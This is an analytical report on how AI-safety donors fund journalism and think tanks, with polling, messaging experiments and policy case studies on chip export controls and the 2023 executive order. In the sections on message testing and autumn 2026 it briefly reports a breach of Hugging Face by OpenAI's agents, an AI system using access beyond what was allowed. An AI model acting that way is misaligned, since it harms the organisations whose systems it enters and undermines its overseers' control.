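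### The Pulitzer Center's different view of the risks

The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit in Washington that funds reporting on many subjects, takes nearly the opposite view of AI. Its announcement *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists from five continents who will spend ten months investigating data centres, government algorithms and surveillance. It accuses technology companies of buying influence over the media with grants and of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". A reporter who thinks extinction is a serious possibility might hesitate to apply for the fellowship, just as a sceptic might have hesitated over the Tarbell Center's older advertisement.

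The Pulitzer Center offers each fellow up to $25,000, a third of the lowest Tarbell salary, and most fellows already work or freelance for a news outlet. For the first time, it also requires each fellow to carry out an "impact plan" to get the findings to affected communities and policymakers. The announced terms of Tarbell's new grants include no such requirement. The center credits earlier fellows' work with leading to new legislation in Brazil. By requiring an impact plan, it is asking reporters to take on part of a campaigner's job.

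Its funders include the MacArthur and Ford foundations and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar Network has been an investor in Anthropic since 2024, when it bought shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate. It also appears on *Donors*, the funder list of Proof News, an investigative outlet that follows the Institute for Nonprofit News standard. One Anthropic investor therefore supports journalism that treats extinction as an industry story, while another's fortune supports the Tarbell Center. Whether a donor has owned Anthropic shares is evidently a poor guide to what its recipients will think about AI, and the donor's own opinions seem a much better one.

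The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) criticises *The Washington Post* for publishing editorials and other pieces in favour of data centres, often without clearly telling readers that its owner, Jeff Bezos, has a stake in Amazon. The same criticism applies to the essay, which doesn't mention the center's funder Omidyar Network or its shares in Anthropic, although the center names the funder elsewhere.

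Editors who worry about how funders select reporters could take reporters from both the Tarbell and Pulitzer programmes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has hosted Tarbell fellows and now has a reporter in the Pulitzer programme, so an outlet can work with both. Reporters with different assumptions in the same newsroom might catch mistakes that neither funder's network would notice.

### Missing disclosures and missing evidence of interference

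NBC's disclosure did not become normal practice. In August, Briceno (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, that *TIME* and The Verge were not telling readers that the Tarbell Center funded their AI reporters. Both outlets also have ties to OpenAI, which signed licensing deals in 2024 with *TIME* and The Verge's parent company, Vox Media. Readers would need to know about both the funding and the licensing deals to judge the outlets' coverage of either organisation.

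A more prominent dispute followed in November. *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a report by the American financial blog ZeroHedge about Jasmine Sun, a writer newly hired by *The New York Times*. Sun had received $50,000 from Omidyar Network's reporter-in-residence programme in the first half of the year. On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the newspaper published her essay on what the company's employees believed and whether its safety mission could survive the listing. The essay did not mention the $50,000. Omidyar Network had paid $1.5 million for its Anthropic shares, which were worth more than $55 million when trading opened the next day.

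ZeroHedge has a poor record for accuracy, but nobody quoted in the article denied the payments. Omidyar Network said its resident reporters had full editorial autonomy. Crosson pointed out that the Tarbell Center had funded a different piece by Sun, an August article on data centres that disclosed the grant. That was a fair point, since the center's connection to the *Times* essay was remote. Omidyar Network's connection was much closer, because it had recently paid the author and owned part of the company she was writing about. Readers should have been told. A corrupt bargain is implausible, since no single essay was likely to move the price of a $1.5 trillion company, but readers can't judge that for themselves if they don't know about the tie.

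The article also raised a Transformer piece of 9 November in which the editor called on Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. Huang resigned three days later, and the board reappointed him on 23 November. Transformer's ethics page already named Coefficient Giving as its main funder, so the tie was public. It is also hard to see what a donor with an interest in Anthropic would have gained, because Nvidia supplies Anthropic's chips and has invested in it.

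OpenAI, the Washington Examiner, Fox News and ZeroHedge had strong reasons to look for a donor who had ordered, changed or stopped a story, but none has identified one. 凤凰网 reported no direct evidence that investors had interfered with Sun's work. The failure to find such a donor is some evidence against interference, but they worked mostly from published articles and lists of donors, which wouldn't show private pressure like that in the New America email.

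There is also some evidence of independence. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises political groups on its own side of the debate for hiding their donors, and credits Leading the Future, on the opposing side, with disclosing all of its donors. It also discusses Public First Action, which Anthropic has funded. The article would be stronger evidence if Public First Action were one of Transformer's funders.

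Critics have changed their accusation. In 2025 the Washington Examiner described the Tarbell Center's donors as effective altruists with an ideology and did not mention Anthropic. Less than a year later it published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), which shifted the focus to the company's allies. If donors wanted to help Anthropic, the reporters they support should go easy on it, but Tani found fellows' stories that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. If donors mainly choose people who share their concerns, those reporters should write more than others about the dangers of AI, whichever company is responsible. The Examiner's review and the older fellowship advertisement weakly support the explanation that donors choose like-minded people.

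Disclosure would be much easier to fix. The Tarbell Center asks newsrooms to tell readers about its support but doesn't require it, and in August at least two had not done so. Since the center pays the fellows' salaries, it could require a disclosure line under every article as a condition of the placement, without reviewing the articles before publication.

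## Effects on public opinion: experiments, polls and audience figures

Writing about existential risk from AI can change public opinion only if enough people see it and it persuades them. Experiments can test persuasion fairly well. Reach is harder to establish because the organisations publish few audience figures. National polls can't separate the organisations' influence from that of everything else people hear about AI.

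### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

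The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
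| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would appear to be confirmed by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold.

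Reading the headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by an average of about 0.28 points. This is a noticeable but limited effect for a minute's reading. In every group, participants still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

If catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The June experiment, which was larger and had every participant rate all the statements instead of one from each category, found a small, insignificant change in the opposite direction. The June result deserves more weight, but the May result is a reason to keep the question open.

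A larger problem is that participants could rate bias and extinction equally highly, whereas legislators and newspapers have limited time and staff and must choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

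### Longer texts and a book talk

Two newer studies used more than headlines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers gave another group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One was apparently an overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety. If so, this is a rare direct test of something one of these organisations published.

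The 97 people whose answers counted became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinion had changed than if it had not. The results were inconclusive on whether opinion changed about the possibility of humans losing control of AI, which is the central claim in most writing about existential risk.

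The finding about society is more reliable because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The two surveys asked different questions about safety testing, so some of the apparent change could come from the wording. Hou and colleagues also compared this group only with its own earlier answers, not with the people who had read neutral articles, who would have made a useful control group.

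The other study measured opinions at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They matched before and after answers from 89 of the roughly 180 people there.

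The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Newcomers may be easier to persuade, but a sample of fifteen people who chose to attend this talk is too small and self-selected to show that. There was no control group, the audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers, and people answered the second survey right after hearing a persuasive speaker. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. Neither study surveyed people again weeks later, so their opinions may have drifted back.

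### Which messages make people act

Campaigners care more about whether people act on a message than whether they believe it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages, so each person saw each message three or four times on average.

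Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, although it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest it did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't measure any of them. It measured which messages people preferred, so the ranking doesn't show how many people each message would persuade. Several of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, or for the campaign agency Blue State.

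Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, set out to measure willingness to act more directly. Its proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, requests $52,750 for these experiments, mostly for a researcher's salary. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the lab later randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index only compares the harms with one another and doesn't show how many people the text about extinction influenced.

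Messages about jobs did much better in the American test than in the British one, perhaps because the tests measured different things. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with these views might well call a message about jobs compelling but not sign anything.

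The forum post uses some other evidence less carefully. It contrasts about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania, but attending a protest takes far more time than signing a petition. It also cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation's staff, writing with Trippenbach, describe that concern as steady, at about 60% in various polls. The 67% and 36% figures probably come from different questions, in which case the fall may never have happened.

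Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the order of the argument matters. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a research firm, had conservative and liberal focus groups rate messages moment by moment as they heard them. The most successful account began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents before turning to catastrophe. Focus groups are too small for percentages, but this result agrees with the rankings. Extinction seems to be a poor opening for a general audience, even if it works at the end of an argument.

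### The distraction argument

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became prominent in 2023. A *Nature* editorial, as quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, said that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. The usual answer to critics who call the danger speculative, summed up in the reply's title, is that a large enough catastrophe deserves attention even if it is fairly unlikely.

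*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from articles and interviews. Its premises are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The conclusion is that such talk distracts people from the harms AI is causing now.

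They object to each step of the argument. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Executives already had power and access, and in industries such as tobacco they have usually played down risks. Google responded quickly when its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images, so companies evidently still worry about present embarrassments. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Finally, attention isn't a fixed quantity, and rules meant to prevent one kind of harm may help prevent the other.

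Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent extinction, so people who fear different harms could want different rules.

Their objections are stronger against the claim that talk of extinction caused the four effects than against the worry about limited time and money. The California example shows that a governor can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but it doesn't show how many such bills there would have been without that talk. One of the paper's authors also worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The experiments give better grounds for doubting that individual readers become less worried about present harms. Testing the effect on institutions would require comparing how legislators' time, research grants and newsroom staff were divided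 before and after existential risk became a common subject.

### What Americans have told pollsters since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
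|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Opinion among people aged 30 and over has changed little since then, but concern among younger adults has kept rising. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) links their concern to fear that AI will take jobs. The latest survey took place in late June 2026, before an eventful summer and autumn.

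Other pollsters word their questions differently but get a similar balance of answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. The size of the gap depended partly on whether the survey offered a middle answer, which many people chose when it was available.

Questions about policy produce larger majorities. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, 64% of respondents said AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The second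 goal is close to what people who write about existential risk want, but respondents may have been thinking of something more ordinary, such as being able to appeal to a person when software rejects their loan application.

However, few people vote on the subject, and someone can dislike AI and support strict rules while hardly thinking about either. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

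### Did donors manufacture public distrust?

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, claimed that donors linked to effective altruism had funded a campaign that made Americans distrust AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that he also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them.

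The timing doesn't fit Sacks's claim well, but the big jump in concern is weaker evidence than it looks. Pew carried out its 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one in the summer of 2023. Millions of people tried a chatbot in between, but those months also saw heavy press coverage of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, both released in that period. Supporters of Sacks could therefore attribute the jump to the campaigners, and opponents to ChatGPT.

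The following years are a better test. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled between 2024 and 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026, yet the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI went from 51% to 50% to 52%. If the donors were paying to make the public distrust AI, the extra money had very little effect. Sacks could answer that the early publicity had already convinced everyone open to persuasion, or that recipients hadn't yet spent the new grants. Most of the money also went to technical research, which was never likely to affect a poll. This explains why concern barely changed, but it undermines the idea of a billion-dollar publicity campaign.

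The reasons people give for distrusting AI only partly support Sacks's critics. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry more about cheating, bias and lost jobs than about extinction. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. But when pollsters ask about losing control of AI, about 60% say they worry about that too. People may say yes to almost any worry a pollster suggests. We also can't tell from people's reasons where they got them, since some of the journalism these donors fund is about jobs, deepfakes and chatbots.

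Comparisons between countries are a stronger objection to Sacks's argument. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans were mainly concerned, as were about half of Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks. Italy, Brazil and Greece have hardly any organisations of the kind described here. In South Korea the figure was 16%. The poll that Sacks cited is not much better for his argument. In the Netherlands, only 36% thought AI products did more good than harm, slightly fewer than in the United States. The protest group PauseAI began in the Netherlands, but Dutch campaigners' budgets are tiny compared with those in Washington.

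China is a poor comparison because many other differences matter more than its lack of American philanthropists, including government control of the press and decades of rapid growth that people associate with technology.

None of this rules out a small effect. A generous assumption would be that 5% of American adults regularly read articles about existential risk, and that these articles affect them as much as the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. If 28 in 100 of those readers moved one step up a five-point scale, 1.4% of all adults would have moved. A standard national poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not reliably detect that change or identify its cause.

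Polls can show when opinion changed and which groups changed most. To learn whether these organisations caused any of the change, a researcher would need to compare people who saw their work with similar people who didn't. The Tarbell Center could help by recording which newsrooms narrowly missed getting a fellow, since their readers would make a reasonable comparison group. For now, the claim that donors created most of the distrust looks wrong, but nobody has shown that they had no effect on it.

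### How many people see the work

Newsletters reach too few people to affect a national poll directly. Transformer had just over 11,000 subscribers in April 2026 and aimed to pass 20,000 by the end of the year. Eleven thousand is about 0.004% of American adults, and many subscribers work in the field or live abroad. This makes the newsletter an unlikely source of mass anxiety, but it doesn't mean the newsletter has failed, because its editors want to reach decision makers.

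*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, reached a far larger audience. The project counted close to a million visitors to the website within weeks of publication, and a video about the scenario by the careers charity 80,000 Hours later drew several million views. Some of the readers were senior officials, whose views matter more for policy than for measures of public opinion. The number of people who read the whole scenario was probably lower than the visitor count, because it is long and website counts usually include people who leave after a few paragraphs.

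*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary with an Oscar-winning director and strong reviews, did surprisingly badly in cinemas. It opened in 786 American cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend, which is $822 per cinema, or about 74 tickets over three days. It took $86 per cinema on the fourth day, a Monday, when few people go to the cinema. The $713,480 (roughly 64,000 tickets) that some people in the field quote as the film's total covers only those four days, so the final audience must have been larger, and streaming would add more. Those who bought tickets were probably interested in AI already.

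Online video may be a cheaper way to reach people. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos. They began with the number of minutes people had watched and adjusted it for quality:

adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The last three terms are weights for how valuable the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what the funder wants people to learn. Dividing a video's cost by its adjusted minutes gives its cost per adjusted minute.

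Suppose a hypothetical 15-minute video costs $12,000 and gets 200,000 views, and the average viewer watches 40% of it. Viewers spend 200,000 × 15 × 0.4 = 1.2 million minutes on it, so each minute costs one cent. If the three weights are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, which gives 432,000 adjusted minutes at about 2.8 cents each.

The unadjusted figure is useful for comparing formats. If *The AI Doc* runs for about 100 minutes, its first four days in cinemas produced 6.4 million minutes of viewing. Videos that performed like the hypothetical one would provide as much for $64,000, which would hardly pay for a cinema release. The weights are much less reliable, because they depend on subjective judgements of the audience and message. Someone who considered the example's viewers half as valuable would double its adjusted cost, even with the same data.

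The formula also treats viewing time as valuable in itself. A million minutes watched by people who already agree would score the same as a million watched by people who change their minds, unless whoever sets the audience weight allows for the difference. Funders could measure changes of opinion by asking a random sample of viewers a few questions before and after a video, and again a month later. This would cost little compared with making the videos, and would let funders calculate a cost per changed opinion.

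Manifund also helps people raise money for work of this kind, so it benefits if donors conclude that video is good value. That is a reason to redo the calculation with one's own weights, which anyone can do, but not a reason to reject it.

### The autumn of 2026

Events inside AI companies can attract more attention than anything these organisations publish. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards.

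Coxon's warning carried weight because Coxon was leaving one of the companies concerned, and grants can't easily buy that kind of credibility. Newsletters and think tanks may still have affected what happened next, because reporters needed people who could explain the warning at short notice, and years of articles about extinction had made the idea less strange than it would have been in 2015. Nobody has measured either contribution.

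YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Other events in those months, including the Hugging Face breach, may also have affected opinion, so the poll can't isolate the effect of one resignation. If the increase in concern lasts, it should appear in Pew's next annual survey. The gap between the parties may matter more in the long run, because people who come to see AI risk as the other party's cause may stop listening to warnings about it.

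Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, examined more than 10,000 online posts about the backlash over AI to learn about the public argument. Posts have an advantage over polls because people choose the subject and words themselves, without a list of worries to prompt them.

Social media posts are a poor guide to how many people hold an opinion. Pew found in 2021 that a quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the posts by American adults there. Ten thousand posts may therefore come from a fairly small number of talkative people, and some may come from automated accounts. The results of studies of posts also depend on which search terms the researchers used and how they sorted posts that were sarcastic or about several things.

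The Midas Project has an interest in the result. It campaigns on AI companies' safety promises, and OpenAI has subpoenaed it. Evidence that public anger at AI companies was widespread and genuine would help its cause, and evidence that donors had organised that anger would help Sacks. An outside researcher could check the work by labelling a few hundred of the same posts without seeing Model Republic's labels, then comparing the two sets.

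## Routes from think tanks to governments

Think tanks can affect policy without changing public opinion, because fairly few people write a government's rules on AI. Charities can reach them in several ways that don't count as lobbying. But a meeting or a citation only proves that an official came across an idea, and the official may have already agreed with it.

### Contact and influence

| Route | Evidence of contact | Evidence of influence |
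|---|---|---|
| Reports | A policy document cites the report | The policy repeats an unusual number or phrase that first appeared in the report |
| Invited testimony | A committee hears the author | Members change a bill to match the advice |
| Briefings | A diary records the meeting | Drafts from before and after the meeting differ in the way the think tank wanted |
| Paid fellowships | A fellow works in the office | The office acts differently from similar offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one |
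| Public posts | A researcher joins the government | Records or colleagues confirm that the researcher won an argument inside it |

Outsiders can usually find the evidence in the middle column within an hour, but the evidence in the last column tends to stay in government files. Most claims about influence therefore rely on evidence of contact and a plausible account of its effect.

Think tank staff testify before the U.S. Congress. *Senate Hearing 118-136* (U.S. Senate, 2023), on threats from advanced technology, lists three witnesses, all from think tanks: the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The heads of RAND and CSET were among the five witnesses at a House hearing three months earlier, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Jason Matheny, RAND's president, has also spoken to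 the House intelligence committee about synthetic biology and AI. RAND published his statement, but it doesn't show whether he changed any member's mind.

A paper read by a senior official doesn't necessarily change policy. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, but the administration spent much of that year removing rules on AI.

Staff moves are common well beyond the network that Coefficient Giving funds. For example, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball, who helped to shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, would lead a new team there on AI policy and the company's internal governance. Former officials bring companies knowledge of how the government works, while a government that hires from a think tank gets someone who has already worked out a policy in detail.

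### CSET and the chip export controls

CSET is the example people usually cite to show that an AI think tank can change policy. Matheny founded it in 2019 with funding almost entirely from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its researchers soon began studying how the United States could limit China's access to advanced computer chips.

Flynn compared controls on software, algorithms, data, chips and the machines that make chips in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2020 he and a colleague, Saif Khan, argued for stricter controls on chipmaking machines. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020), they also proposed that once China could no longer make or import advanced chips freely, the United States and its allies should sell it chips for civilian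 uses only. They warned that the policy would depend on allies' cooperation.

Khan's CSET brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) set out the argument about supply chains at greater length. In March 2021, he and two colleagues followed it with a report on China's progress in making chipmaking machines. A summary on CSET's website described this report as a security checklist for the next head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs export controls. A month later, Khan joined the National Security Council.

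The bureau issued its new controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the software used to design them and the equipment used to make them. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that they also applied to foreign manufacturers that relied on American technology. Lawfare notes that another part stopped exports that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment.

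The controls on equipment closely match what CSET had proposed two years before. The controls on chips went further, covering civilian as well as military buyers. The government also acted before the Netherlands and Japan, the other main makers of the equipment, had agreed to join. That July, CSET's staff had published a warning about an earlier unilateral attempt to cut off trade in satellites, which had hurt American companies. CSET could have claimed much more credit for the controls, but in its review of the year it said only that the satellite case had become part of the discussion after October.

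The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, recommended controls on equipment before CSET did. *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* (Abdelhady, 2020) described this advice in January 2020. The commission preferred to act with the Netherlands and Japan. *Technology Protection*, from the commission's final report, again called for narrow controls on particular technologies. Matheny was one of the commissioners, so the commission's recommendations are not independent support for CSET's position.

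CSET's researchers also supplied evidence about the Chinese military. For *Silicon Twist*, they went through 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. The study was good evidence that the army could buy American chips, but not of how much it depended on them, because the number of chips was tiny and the records covered only public contracts.

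The best evidence of influence concerns people who moved from think tanks into government. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which drew on government records, reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month. The arrangement was made under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow experts. Semafor had called Buchanan one of the main architects of the chip controls. He told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

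The Examiner stressed that Dustin Moskovitz, who funded CSET, had invested in Anthropic, which later supported export controls. A plan to help Anthropic is unlikely, because Flynn and Khan made their proposal ten months before the company's first funding round. CSET's main contribution was probably to pay people to work out a complicated policy before anyone in power wanted it, and then to supply some of the people who carried it out.

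The policy has had mixed results. According to CSIS (2025), Nvidia and other companies went on selling China slightly slower chips that were almost as useful for training AI, so the government extended the controls in October 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a later Biden rule that would have limited sales to most of the world. The Examiner called this "the rule restricting chip exports", but it was separate from the 2022 controls, which the administration has weakened in other ways. The Wire China (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had begun striking deals directly with the president. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much better chip than the controls had allowed.

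### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI is easier to trace, because its staff told Congress what they wanted in exact numbers.

On 19 April 2023, Matheny advised senators to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report large AI projects (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He suggested a threshold of 10²⁷ "bit operations" for a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Bit operations are the number of calculations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so with the 16-bit numbers common in AI, 10²⁷ bit operations is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations. In June, he simplified the threshold to 10²⁶ operations (Matheny, 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

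His colleague Jeff Alstott used the same figure in September, when he gave senators six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Biden signed the order on 30 October. A year later, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released a letter to Matheny in which Senator Ted Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six". The table compares Alstott's advice with the order's text (Federal Register, 2023).

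| Alstott's recommendation | The executive order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners must report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second. The order tells officials to propose identity checks, but only for foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must keep them secure | The same threshold, but developers only have to report their security measures |
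| Independent assessors should examine these models, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers must report the results of their own safety tests. The government gets no power to hold a model back |
| Companies should get legal protection when they share safety problems | Nothing similar in the order's section on safety |
| Companies that make DNA to order, or sell machines for it, must check their customers | Officials must write a framework that encourages suppliers to screen customers |
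| Suppliers must screen DNA sequences longer than 50 base pairs for danger | The framework covers screening but the order sets no length. Researchers with federal funding must use suppliers that follow it |

Cruz was wrong about the content of the rules. The order deals with five of Alstott's six subjects, but in nearly every case the White House replaced a requirement with a report or an incentive. It also relaxed the threshold for clusters. The best Nvidia chip of the time could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the order's threshold of 10²⁰ was equivalent to roughly 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's.

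Even so, the order probably owes something to the earlier testimony. It relies on the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had advised, and sets the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Someone else might have chosen that number, since it is the first round figure above the training compute of the largest models of the day, but the legal basis was a less obvious choice. The order also sets a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which neither man had proposed in his testimony.

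According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order, especially for the section on safety. Matheny had told colleagues shortly before the order came out that RAND's work had informed it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's spokesman defending this as ordinary think tank business. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order and that its researchers had answered requests from policymakers. Both accounts can be true, since Matheny's staff could have written drafts without him.

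The officials who asked for help may already have wanted a reporting rule and turned to RAND because they knew what it would recommend. They also knew Matheny and Alstott, who had both worked in the White House before joining RAND. So RAND probably influenced the details of the rule most. Such details can matter a lot, because a threshold, for example, determines which companies a rule covers.

Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $16 million that year, partly for work on AI risk, and Matheny was one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board until he resigned in December 2023. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that members of the House science committee worried that RAND might gain similar influence over the agency responsible for testing AI models. Critics had good reason to ask about these ties, but nobody has produced evidence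 that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic chose the recommendations, and a reporting duty also burdened Anthropic.

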